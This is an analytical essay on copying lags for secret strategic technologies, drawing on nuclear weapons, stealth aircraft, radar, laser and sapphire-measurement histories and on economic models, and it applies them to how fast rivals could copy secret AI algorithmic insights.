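# How long secret strategic technologies stayed uncopied once rivals knew they existed

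## What a copying lag is and why it matters for AI

A copying lag is the time between the first working demonstration of a technology and a rival's first working equivalent. The Soviet Union's lag on the atomic bomb was about four years. Nobody knows what the lag will be for the methods that companies now use to build artificial intelligence (AI), or how long others would take to acquire a much better method that one laboratory kept secret. AI's own record is short, so the natural place to look is the longer record of older secrets in weapons, ciphers and industrial processes. That record is useful only if its dates measure the same thing, and often they don't.

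### Where the clock starts and stops

Alder and Birch are two invented laboratories. In January 2030 Alder trains a model by a new method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power, and tells nobody how. In October 2030 Birch hears from an investor that Alder has such a method. Birch's managers argue about the rumour for nine months, and in July 2031 they give a team the staff and chips to try to reproduce it. The team completes its first successful training run in January 2033. In January 2034 Birch's customers get a product that uses the method.

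| The clock starts when | Months to Birch's first successful run | Months to Birch's product |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's method first works (January 2030) | 36 | 48 |
| Birch learns of it (October 2030) | 27 | 39 |
| Birch begins a serious effort (July 2031) | 18 | 30 |

By the definition above, the copying lag is 36 months. "First working demonstration" means the first time the technology works, whether or not any outsider sees it. A historian could also correctly write "eighteen months" or "four years" by measuring between different events. For someone at Alder who wants to know how long the secret will protect the firm, the right starting point is January 2030. For someone who wants to know how hard the method is to find, it is July 2031, because Birch wasn't looking before then.

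Published figures for technological leads do not all measure copying time. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a thesis by a US Air Force intelligence officer, puts Britain's lead in early-warning radar at about nine months, the American lead in atomic weapons at under five years and the American lead in stealth aircraft at nearly twenty. Only the atomic figure ends at a rival's first working equivalent. Germany already had radar in 1940, and by Brow's account its sets were better than the British ones. Britain's lead was in joining radar to the control of its fighters, and Brow ends that lead when Germany turned its own radars to air defence. He ends the stealth lead in 2002, when Chinese and Russian defences were starting to offset it and a Washington think tank had just issued its first public papers on such defences. Neither China nor Russia had a stealth aircraft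 in service at the time.

The stealth case also shows that a lag may never end. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Lin-Greenberg, 2024), lists four ways a state can respond to a new weapon: adopt it, counter it, seek allies, or stay out of the way. If a rival chooses to counter the weapon, the length of the lag doesn't show how hard copying it would have been.

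### What a follower can get hold of

Birch's team needed eighteen months with only a rumour to go on. Other kinds of help could have changed that figure. Five are worth distinguishing because they leak through different channels and save different parts of the work.

- Existence knowledge is knowing that something works, without knowing how. Birch had this from October 2030.
- Route knowledge is knowing which of several possible approaches worked. Had the investor added that the gain came from the way Alder chooses its training data, and not from the design of the network, Birch could have dropped most of its candidate projects on the first day.
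- Design information is explicit: the drawings, measurements, code or documents that say how to make the thing.
- A specimen is the thing itself, such as a captured aircraft or a copy of a trained model. The follower can take it apart or watch how it behaves and work back to how its makers built it, which is reverse engineering.
- People bring tacit knowledge, the skill that they have from practice and cannot fully write down.

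Tacit knowledge is the least obvious of these. A baker can feel that a dough needs more water but can't convey that feel in a recipe, however carefully written. Likewise, an engineer who has run many large training jobs may know which odd readings are harmless and which mean the run is about to fail. A follower who steals every document still lacks this knowledge, and has to hire someone who has it or learn it by making the same mistakes. However, some of what people call tacit knowledge is ordinary knowledge that nobody bothered to record, and a good interviewer could get it out of an engineer in an afternoon. Only the rest is tacit in the strict sense and forces a follower to hire or practise.

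A rival that knows which technical approach works does not have to search for it, but may still have to pay the full cost of everything else, such as building reactors. Citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Brow reports that later nuclear states do not have to fund the wrong research paths that the United States tried during the Manhattan Project, though they still face very high costs.

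The value of any of this help is the counterfactual saving, which is the time the follower would have needed without the help minus the time it took. The length of the lag doesn't measure this saving. Suppose the lag was three years, and Birch would have found the method in January 2035 without the rumour. Then the rumour saved two years. If Birch would have found it in January 2033 anyway, the rumour saved nothing, but the lag would still be three years. We can't observe what would have happened without the rumour, so the value of spies and leaks is much harder to establish than the dates. When a lag is short, the explanation may be independent invention, which means reaching the same result without information from the first inventor. Britain and Germany built their radars in the 1930s with very little knowledge of each other's work.

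### Hiding that the problem is solved

Secrecy can cover a method's existence as well as its details, though most discussion of secrecy is about the details. Stealth aircraft are the standard example of keeping a method's existence secret.

The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Halving the cross-section therefore cuts the detection distance by only about a sixth, and cutting the distance to a tenth requires a ten-thousandfold reduction. In the early 1970s most designers concluded from this that the subject was not worth their time. Lockheed's engineers then found a way to get the very large reductions, and the US government kept even the existence of the programme secret. Alan Brown, one of those engineers, later said that the secrecy was meant to protect information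 but also to deny an adversary "the knowledge that a problem has ...", a remark Brow quotes from Bill Sweetman's history of the aircraft. An adversary that still thought the problem was hopeless would be unlikely to spend a generation funding work on it.

In the invented example, Brown's kind of secrecy affects the eighteen months between Alder's success and Birch's decision to try, and ordinary secrecy about the method affects the eighteen months after that. A pioneer that loses Brown's kind of secrecy can still keep its method secret.

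It is unclear how much time secrecy gained for stealth. Sweetman thought other countries would have pushed much harder had they known what reductions the Americans were getting. That is a reasonable guess, but another explanation is that the Soviet Union had the scientists and industry to try but had committed itself to air defence instead. Comparing three cases, Brow concludes that security lengthens an advantage only slightly, and matters less than a clear strategy for using the technology and an unsettled international scene. Three cases are too few to support much of a ranking, but his doubt is a useful check on Brown's remark, which explains why the secrecy existed but doesn't measure what it achieved.

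Rivals usually learn that a secret technology works when its owner uses it. Horowitz calls this the demonstration point. According to Brow's account of the theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), an innovation normally starts to spread after a major demonstration. Every other state then knows that the capability is at least feasible, and has to decide whether it threatens the balance of power and how to respond. Brow puts the demonstration point for stealth at the Gulf War of 1991, although the US government had shown the aircraft to the public in November 1988. Rivals therefore learned about stealth in stages, finding out in 1988 that the aircraft existed and in 1991 what it could do against a real air-defence network.

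Governments often reveal on purpose that a secret technology exists. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and Montgomery (2019) argues that because military strength is hard to gauge from outside, deterrence can require a demonstration that makes a capability credible. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identify three crisis situations in which a state may gain by revealing a secret capability: when doing so can substitute for military action, lower the risk in a game of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. A company with a better AI model has a similar incentive to reveal it, because it has to show the model to customers in order to sell it.

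### Algorithmic insights

The AI secrets in question have a name. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, defined algorithmic insights as the "techniques, methods, and design know-how that materially improve" AI systems. They sort them by stage:

- Some insights concern training itself, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
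- Some apply after the main training, such as tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Others make a finished model cheaper or more capable in use.

The definition leaves out chips, raw data, methods that are already public, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Stolen weights give a thief a working system at once. An insight does not, but he can apply it to every later model he trains, provided he has the chips, data and engineers.

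This category is very mixed, and the five kinds of help apply to it unevenly. Some insights fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call, and for a secret like that, route knowledge is very nearly the whole design. Other insights are training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code, and some exist only as a few researchers' tacit knowledge. Insights also differ in how much a demonstration reveals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, as an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, and rivals did copy it fast. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the model's behaviour, so a laboratory could release a visibly good model and still conceal that it had solved any particular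 problem.

An insight can also lose its value before anyone copies it. The RAND team uses "shelf life" for the time an insight stays useful to its owner, which can end when another party finds the same thing or a better technique makes it obsolete. The team estimates that shelf life ranges from weeks to years. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the range is so wide that a single copying lag for "AI secrets" would mean little.

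### What a lead of months or years is worth

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that, among models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower cut off from all of that progress would need about three times the leader's computing power after one year, and about 64 times as much after four years, the length of the Soviet lag on the bomb.

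These figures are upper limits. The rate covers the whole field, including published work, so one laboratory's secrets can account for only part of the gain. Any real follower would also keep improving while it waits. Hardware can make up some of the difference too. The same authors estimate that computing power for training leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a threefold handicap equals roughly eight months of growth for anyone who can get the chips. The algorithmic lag matters much more for a country that can't get them.

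According to Horowitz's theory, as Lin-Greenberg summarises it, a first mover gains relative power in proportion to how long its monopoly lasts, while late adopters face lower barriers and so gain an edge over the pioneer once they adopt. In Coe's (2011) model of arms diffusion, one side may start a war to stop the other from obtaining a new technology. When one side already has the technology, war becomes more likely as the expected shift in power becomes larger, more probable or more durable. The copying lag directly affects how durable that shift is. Coe's examples are muskets and nuclear weapons, so applying the model to AI is an extrapolation, but by the same logic a rival that expects to catch up within months has little reason to take drastic action.

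People disagree about whether a short lead in AI is worth much. The ChinaTalk commentary *AI Race* claims that even very short-term differences in capability threaten competitors with long-term consequences. For that to be true, the leader must use the lead to do something the follower can't later undo, or being ahead must help the leader get further ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued instead that advances in narrow AI applications will spread quickly, and first movers will struggle to keep their advantage, if commercial firms drive the research and military algorithms stay close to civilian ones.

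He has since objected to comparing AI with any single weapon. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he called AI a general-purpose technology and said that anyone looking for its equivalent of the stealth bomber or the nuclear weapon was missing the point. He worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs but the American government would be slow to use them, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster. If that happened, the copying lag would overstate the secret's value, because the United States would have left much of that time unused.

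## Theory: what knowing that something works should save

Birch needed 36 months to match Alder, and for half of that time it wasn't trying. For the other half, its team first looked for a method that worked and then prepared a full training run with it. Any copying lag splits up in the same way:

copying lag = delay before starting + search time + building time

The delay ends when the rival commits serious money and people. The search ends when the rival has a route it knows works. Building ends with the first working equivalent, and includes whatever factories, parts and training the rival needs for it. The stages can overlap, since a rich rival may start on a factory before it has settled the design, but the split is good enough to show which stage each kind of help affects.

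| Kind of help | Delay before starting | Search | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence knowledge | Shorter | Same length, but the rival doesn't give up | No change |
| Route knowledge | Shorter | Only the working route left to test | No change |
| Design information | Shorter | Little left to do | Shorter, for whatever the documents cover |
| A specimen | Shorter | Shorter, if the route is visible in it | Shorter for the shape of the parts, less so for how to make them |
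| Skilled people | Shorter, if managers believe them | Shorter | Shorter, above all for work that nobody wrote down |

The first column is nearly the same in every row because other kinds of help usually bring existence knowledge with them. A rival that captures an aircraft also learns that the aircraft flies. Documents stolen before the pioneer has succeeded are an exception, because the thief learns only which route the pioneer believes in, and that route may be wrong. Since it is hard to find a historical rival that had everything except existence knowledge, we have to estimate the separate value of that knowledge partly from theory.

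### Five routes, one year each

Suppose a rival can think of five ways to make something. Each takes a year to test, and the rival tests them one at a time. It thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them works and a 50% chance that exactly one does, but it has no idea which.

Suppose a rival considers ten worlds equally likely. In five of them nothing works, and in each of the other five a different route works. Each failed test of a route rules out one world. After three failures, seven worlds remain, and a route works in only two of them, so the rival's confidence that any route works has fallen from 50% to 2/7, or about 29%.

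| Failures so far | Chance that any route works | Chance that the next test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 11% |
| 2 | 38% | 13% |
| 3 | 29% | 14% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |

Suppose the rival's managers stop funding the work when their confidence drops below 30%, which happens after the third failure. If one of the routes does work, there is a two in five chance that it was fourth or fifth in the queue, in which case the rival gives up before testing it.

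Now suppose the pioneer shows at the start that the technology can work. This rules out the five worlds in which nothing works. The rival's confidence that some route works stays at 100%, because each failure only makes the remaining routes more likely, so the rival never quits. But it still has to find the right route, which is equally likely to take one, two, three, four or five years, so the search takes three years on average. Knowing the right route would cut that to one year.

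Knowing that a technology works can therefore make the recorded lags look longer. Without this knowledge, the rivals that succeed do so in the first, second or third year, for an average of two, whereas all rivals that have it succeed, in an average of three. A historian who looked only at successful copiers would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had slowed them down by a year.

The result depends heavily on the rival's initial confidence. A rival that began at 90% would still be at 64% after four failures. It would never have quit, so knowing that the technology worked would have saved it nothing. A rival that began at 20% would not have run a single test. Most aircraft designers were in roughly that position on stealth in the early 1970s. The example also assumes that the working route is on the rival's list, which a demonstration alone doesn't guarantee.

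### Would a sensible rival give up?

A manager who weighed only expected costs and returns would not follow the 30% rule. The last column of the table shows that the next test becomes more likely to succeed after each failure, because fewer routes remain. If the prize justified paying for the first test at a one-in-ten chance of success, it also justifies paying for the fourth at one in seven. Managers who quit after three failures are judging the project by its past results instead of the chance that the next test will work.

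Giving up makes more sense when a rival can't list its options. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) model such a research race in *Racing with a rearview mirror*. For a given effort, success arrives at a steady average rate if the goal is feasible and never comes if it isn't. The possibilities never run out, so a long failure lowers both confidence that the goal is feasible and the chance that the next try succeeds. When results come without delay, investors put in everything they have until their shared confidence falls to a threshold, then stop forever.

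Results that take time to arrive raise the threshold. For a single investor and a prize worth 1, it is

*p* = (α/λ) × e^(rΔ)

where α is the cost of a unit of effort, λ is the success rate that the effort buys if the goal is feasible, r is the yearly discount rate and Δ is the wait for results in years. If an investor would carry on down to 20% confidence with instant results, then a ten-year wait at a 5% discount rate raises the cut-off to about 33%. Existence knowledge should therefore matter most for slow projects, which uninformed rivals abandon soonest. When several investors compete and the wait is long enough, Klein and colleagues find that they alternate between spending and pausing, for fear that someone else's earlier effort is about to pay off. A rival that has gone quiet may not have quit.

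In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (1997), firms that go without success gradually become pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. The closest thing to a formal account of existence knowledge is an older model, in Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991). Firms in this model don't know how hard a project is, and one of them sees a rival succeed at an intermediate stage. The rival's success puts the firm behind, but it also suggests that the project may be easier than the firm had feared: "If you can do that, why not me?" The firm may slow down or speed up, depending on which effect is larger. Choi suggests that the model may also explain why some firms shelve their innovations, presumably to avoid encouraging rivals.

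These models describe commercial races, where coming second may be worth little. A state that wants a nuclear deterrent gets most of the bomb's value even if it comes second, so the discouraging effect should be weaker and the encouraging effect should usually outweigh it.

Encouragement can also save time indirectly, by making a larger budget easier to approve. If the rival in the example funds all five routes at once, it has its answer in a year, the same as with route knowledge. This takes five team-years of work, compared with an average of three when testing one route at a time. A government will approve the larger budget much more readily if it is certain that one of the routes works than if it sees an even chance that none does. So existence knowledge plus enough money can save as much time as route knowledge, provided that the routes are few and cheap to test.

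None of this shortens building time. If building takes six months, knowing the route cuts the total for search and building by more than half, from 3.5 years to 1.5, but if building takes ten years, it cuts the total only from 13 years to 11.

### Why good information might not help much

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, depends mostly on what the firm already knows. By this argument, the table of help is wrong to treat information as something that a rival either has or lacks. They cite a study of students learning the programming language LISP, in which those who had already learned Pascal, another language, did much better, partly because they already understood what the programming concepts meant.

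A firm acquires this capacity largely as a by-product of doing its own research and manufacturing. The firm needs more of this capacity when the outside knowledge is complex, builds on a long chain of earlier results, changes quickly, or exists mostly in people's heads. Hiring experts is of limited help because they don't know the firm's own equipment, procedures and problems. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding by Lee and Allen that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate.

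In their extreme case, "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field also stops recognizing the signs that it should resume, and catching up later costs more. This adds a second penalty for giving up in the five-route example, because by the time the pioneer demonstrates the technology, the rival may have disbanded the team that had already eliminated three routes.

The evidence in the paper is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal studied the research spending of 1,719 business units in American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977, and found that, broadly, firms spent more where outside knowledge was harder to absorb. Spending rose more with the importance of basic science, which reaches a firm in a less usable form, than with that of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more research where more of it leaked to competitors, although with one of the three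 statistical methods this result fell just short of significance. Firms would have little reason to do this unless research also helped them use what leaked from others, so they seem to pay for the ability to learn. However, the data contain no copying times, so they can't be used to estimate how many months that ability saves.

According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a state that wants a military innovation must be able to pay for it and to change its recruitment, training and operations to suit. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* breaks these requirements down further. The financial factors include the cost of each unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military, since purely military technology is generally harder to copy. The organisational factors include whether the innovation disrupts what the force sees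 as its main task or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots.

His example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy, which invented it in 1918, was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and at first saw the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook Britain, even though Britain had all the information there was.

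Much of what Horowitz describes happens after the copying lag has ended, because a state can have a working carrier long before its navy knows how to use it. During the lag, money mainly affects how long building takes, while an unwilling organisation mainly delays the start. Organisational capacity is also hard to measure, so analysts may be tempted to judge it after the fact. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, object to his use of a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility and think size would be a better measure.

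### The latecomer's advantage

Scholars have long argued that followers should do better than pioneers. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) looked at how continental Europe and Russia industrialised after Britain, and argued that a backward country, once it starts to industrialise, may grow at a different speed and in a different way from the leader. It can borrow many techniques that others have already developed, without repeating the failures behind them. It can also install the newest equipment straight away, because it has few owners of old equipment to object.

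A backward country also lacks things that the pioneer had. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, stresses that followers substituted state action for missing capital, skill and technological capacity. That sounds much like a crash weapons programme, but a nineteenth-century latecomer could openly buy much of its machinery and hire foreigners to run it, while a rival facing a secret can do neither. *Topic 12 Economics Backwardness*, university lecture notes, also points out that Gerschenkron never clearly defined backwardness, so his theory gives no threshold for being too far behind.

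Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) suggest how the latecomer's advantage and absorptive capacity fit together. In their growth model, a country can do modern research only if its people have a minimum level of skill, which depends on how advanced the world's leading technology is. They use this to explain why the richest countries converged in the second half of the twentieth century while the gap between rich and poor countries had widened since the nineteenth. If the same holds for secrets, only a rival above the minimum gets the latecomer's advantage.

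### Predictions for three kinds of technology

These theories are easier to test on particular kinds of technology. A compact idea, such as a new method of encryption, is one an expert could explain in a short conversation. A large industrial process, such as uranium enrichment, needs plants and a trained workforce. A complex machine, such as a jet engine, has many parts that must work together under strain. Most of these authors were not writing about secrets, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

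| Theory | Compact idea | Large industrial process | Complex machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search models | Existence knowledge brings rivals in, and a hint about the route nearly ends the lag | Route knowledge saves years, but building takes most of the time | Little saving once the rival knows the general design |
| Cohen and Levinthal | Quick for rivals already in the field, slow for others | Slow without production experience, and people help more than papers | Slow even with a specimen, and slower for a rival that skipped earlier generations |
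| Horowitz | Quick, because it is cheap, especially if civilian firms use it too | Set by money, and poorer states look for an alternative | Rich and determined states get there, but full use waits for the organisation to change |
| Gerschenkron | Quick | The follower builds faster than the pioneer did, with state money and newer plant | The follower builds faster, and can start from the latest generation |

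All these theorists expect a capable rival to copy a compact idea quickly, so fast copying of such ideas wouldn't favour any one theory. They disagree most about complex machines. On Gerschenkron's view, a rival that never built the earlier generations has nothing to unlearn. Cohen and Levinthal quote the economist Robert Reich for the contrary view: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on." The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have since argued that growing complexity makes modern weapons harder to copy. Horowitz, by contrast, wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that determined adopters of conventional weapons such as tanks, fighter aircraft and submarines generally get the capability or something close to it.

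The most useful cases for testing absorptive capacity are those in which two rivals received similar help. If the theory is right, the rival with more experience in the field should have gained far more from it. The fair test of the latecomer argument is to compare the time the follower spent searching and building with the time the pioneer spent, rather than to measure the lag from the pioneer's success. A follower that started ten years after that success and took three years to do what had taken the pioneer six would have a thirteen-year lag, but its faster work would still fit Gerschenkron's argument.

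## Experiments and laboratory studies of copying from public information

Historical rivals usually had several kinds of help at once, but an experimenter can decide in advance what the copiers are allowed to know. An American weapons laboratory ran such an experiment with the atomic bomb in the 1960s. Later, a sociologist followed civilian laboratories as they tried to reproduce other people's equipment and measurements.

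### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered how many more countries could follow the four that then had the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the work ran from May 1964 to April 1967. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

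Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) give the experiment's rules. The weapon had to have a militarily significant yield, and a few copies had to be enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. The team could use the open literature and unclassified computing support, but had to avoid anything secret. It could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

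Livermore expected this to take a year. It took nearly three, although the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. They chose the harder of the two wartime bomb types, partly because they found it the more appealing problem, and they thought they could have finished the easier type much sooner. Two reviewers of the project remarked that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently. Three years is therefore probably too long an estimate for an equally able team that wanted only a crude weapon quickly.

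Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would work only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion. The report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from.

However, the team built nothing and made no fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. A plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people, according to an estimate in an appendix to the report. Of the three stages of a copying lag, the experiment measured search and left out nearly all of the building. The verdict was also an expert opinion rather than a test result, and outsiders can't check it because most of the report is still secret.

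The team was better placed than a real small country would have been. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing to an intermediary, who passed it to anonymous bomb designers to calculate the result. A real country would have to run such tests itself and interpret the results without help from anyone who had seen a bomb work.

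The experimenters named two advantages over wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. One was "knowing that a bomb could be built", and the other was the large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. They also knew which two types of bomb had worked. No second team worked without these advantages, so we can't say how much time each one saved.

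Even with a second team, the experiment would have been a poor test of how much knowing that a weapon exists helps a rival copy it. That knowledge helps mainly by keeping the rival from giving up, but Dobson and Pipkorn were employees on one-year appointments, and Livermore reappointed them when the year ended with the design unfinished.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers

The Nth Country team shows that clever people can make a lot of progress on a paper design. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines what happens when people have to build a working laser.

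The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which makes it more powerful. No earlier laser of this kind had run at more than about half an atmosphere. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968 and had a more sophisticated version by autumn. Both stayed classified until early 1970, when most British physicists learned of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

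In summer 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed their North American sources. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, including unpublished papers and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. The source also had to have built a laser. Collins heard twice of people who failed after trying to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but no laser of his own.

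Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always contained enough to prove the achievement but never enough to let anyone repeat it. Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, an effective way to withhold information from visitors who didn't know what to ask.

But the experts often didn't know what to tell others either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that this misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

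In a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described another reason that attempts to copy the laser failed. The laser wouldn't fire unless one lead was short. Physicists who had visited a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held a heavy component up near the electrode. Those who worked from a circuit diagram put the component on the bench, the obvious place for it, which made the lead too long.

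Anyone who understands that the length of the lead matters can explain it in one sentence. This knowledge was tacit only in the weak sense that nobody had yet realised it. That kind of barrier wears away as a field matures, and by the time Collins wrote, one journal had published very full building instructions with scale drawings and part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow them began by telephoning the authors to check that the stated tolerances were right.

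Collins can't say how long a laboratory with only the papers would have needed, because most laboratories could ask someone and did. A state copying a rival's secret weapon would not have that option and would have to keep trying. He also admits that he chose a field that suited his argument, since it was new and experimental, and few of its skills were yet part of a physicist's training.

According to a footnote in the paper, however, a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more sophisticated version. If so, they had it well before the Canadians announced anything. This looks like independent invention, although some of the government laboratories in Collins's network also had formal ties with each other. Two years of secrecy seems to have gained the Canadians very little against those two rivals.

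### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Results with sapphire took longer to copy. A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) recounts that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none got above about 50 million until summer 1999.

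The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in summer 1998, and then a Russian physicist worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The group next spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal he had left behind. He then checked his notebooks and told them that this crystal wasn't a good one after all. He came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of work they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

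The Glasgow physicists learned several things from the Russian's method. The crystal hangs from a thread, and any energy that leaks into the thread spoils the reading. The Russian used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group did, and he greased it, sometimes by drawing it across the bridge of his nose. He pumped out less air before each trial run, which halved the pumping time and let him make more runs. Above all, he was patient, and kept making tiny adjustments for days after the Glasgow physicists would have accepted their reading as the true value.

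The Russians had published some of this. Their book recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the thread was drawn short for convenience. Collins divides the knowledge that a visit can pass on into five kinds.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it doesn't travel on paper | In the sapphire case |
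|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back, or the journal has no room for it | Possibly the weaker vacuum in trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs telling | Possibly the short thread |
| Ostensive | It has to be shown or felt | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Parts of the choice of thread and clamp |
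| Uncognised | Nobody knows how they do it, as with speaking a first language | None |

Only the last kind is tacit in the strictest sense, and Collins found no examples of it here. Once someone noticed that a habit mattered, much of it could be put into words. Collins suggests that authors publish how many attempts a result took them, and how many it still takes, so that others know how long to keep trying.

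Helium–neon lasers need very patient alignment, and a physicist who talked to Collins about building them said, "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it". This is a real instance of the five-route example. The sapphire case also shows that existence knowledge comes in degrees. The Western groups had read the Russian claims for years and half believed them. Some wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, perhaps grown for the military. A week in Moscow convinced the Glasgow team that the results were real, though they hadn't seen a single high reading there, and they kept trying through months of failure.

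Twenty years is a poor estimate of how hard the measurement was, because it is counted from the first Russian claims, and Western interest depended on later plans for detectors. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group said in a brief report that it had independently repeated the Russian results using tungsten wire.

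### Could bomb design be forgotten?

Papers about a small laser leave out much of what it takes to build one, and papers about a bomb may leave out more. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they say, the skill would be lost when the designers died. In their view, after a gap of about two generations, people could have every document and still need to reinvent the weapon, so it would have been uninvented in a qualified sense.

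The version of the argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* rests partly on the history of Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. An early plan for the whole laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned a friend against joining because he thought the rest would be easy once the plutonium was available. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

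The rest comes largely from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, who discussed how they worked but nothing classified. By the 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they didn't fully trust them. One designer said the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They filled the gap with judgement, which newcomers learned by working beside older designers and watching their predictions fail. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up. Another thought the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

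MacKenzie lists several reasons to discount this testimony. The laboratories were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests at the time, and designers who said that experience was indispensable were also arguing for continued testing and for their own jobs. The designers had also spent their careers on compact, highly tuned warheads that can fail if conditions are slightly off. One source said that much of the physics of larger, simpler bombs is "quite forgiving".

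Every foreign programme that tested a bomb seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which MacKenzie grants is evidence against a strong version of the argument. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its cleared staff could read Los Alamos documents. The laboratory had deliberately tried a different kind of design. This suggests that using an approach known to work helped the foreign programmes more than access to the files helped Livermore, although a first test may also succeed just because a cautious government waited until it was sure. A successful test also does not show how long the preparation took. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to copy an American design, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to create it.

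### Paper designs and working bombs

The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to refute MacKenzie and Spinardi. Three people with no weapons experience, and no contact with designers except in writing, produced a design that an expert thought would work. Designing a crude bomb on paper therefore doesn't seem to require much of the designers' judgement.

They reasonably reply that much of the tacit knowledge lies in making the weapon. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month, for each weapon system, to decide whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered. Nobody gave Dobson and Selden's drawings to a machinist, so it is not known how many such questions would have come up.

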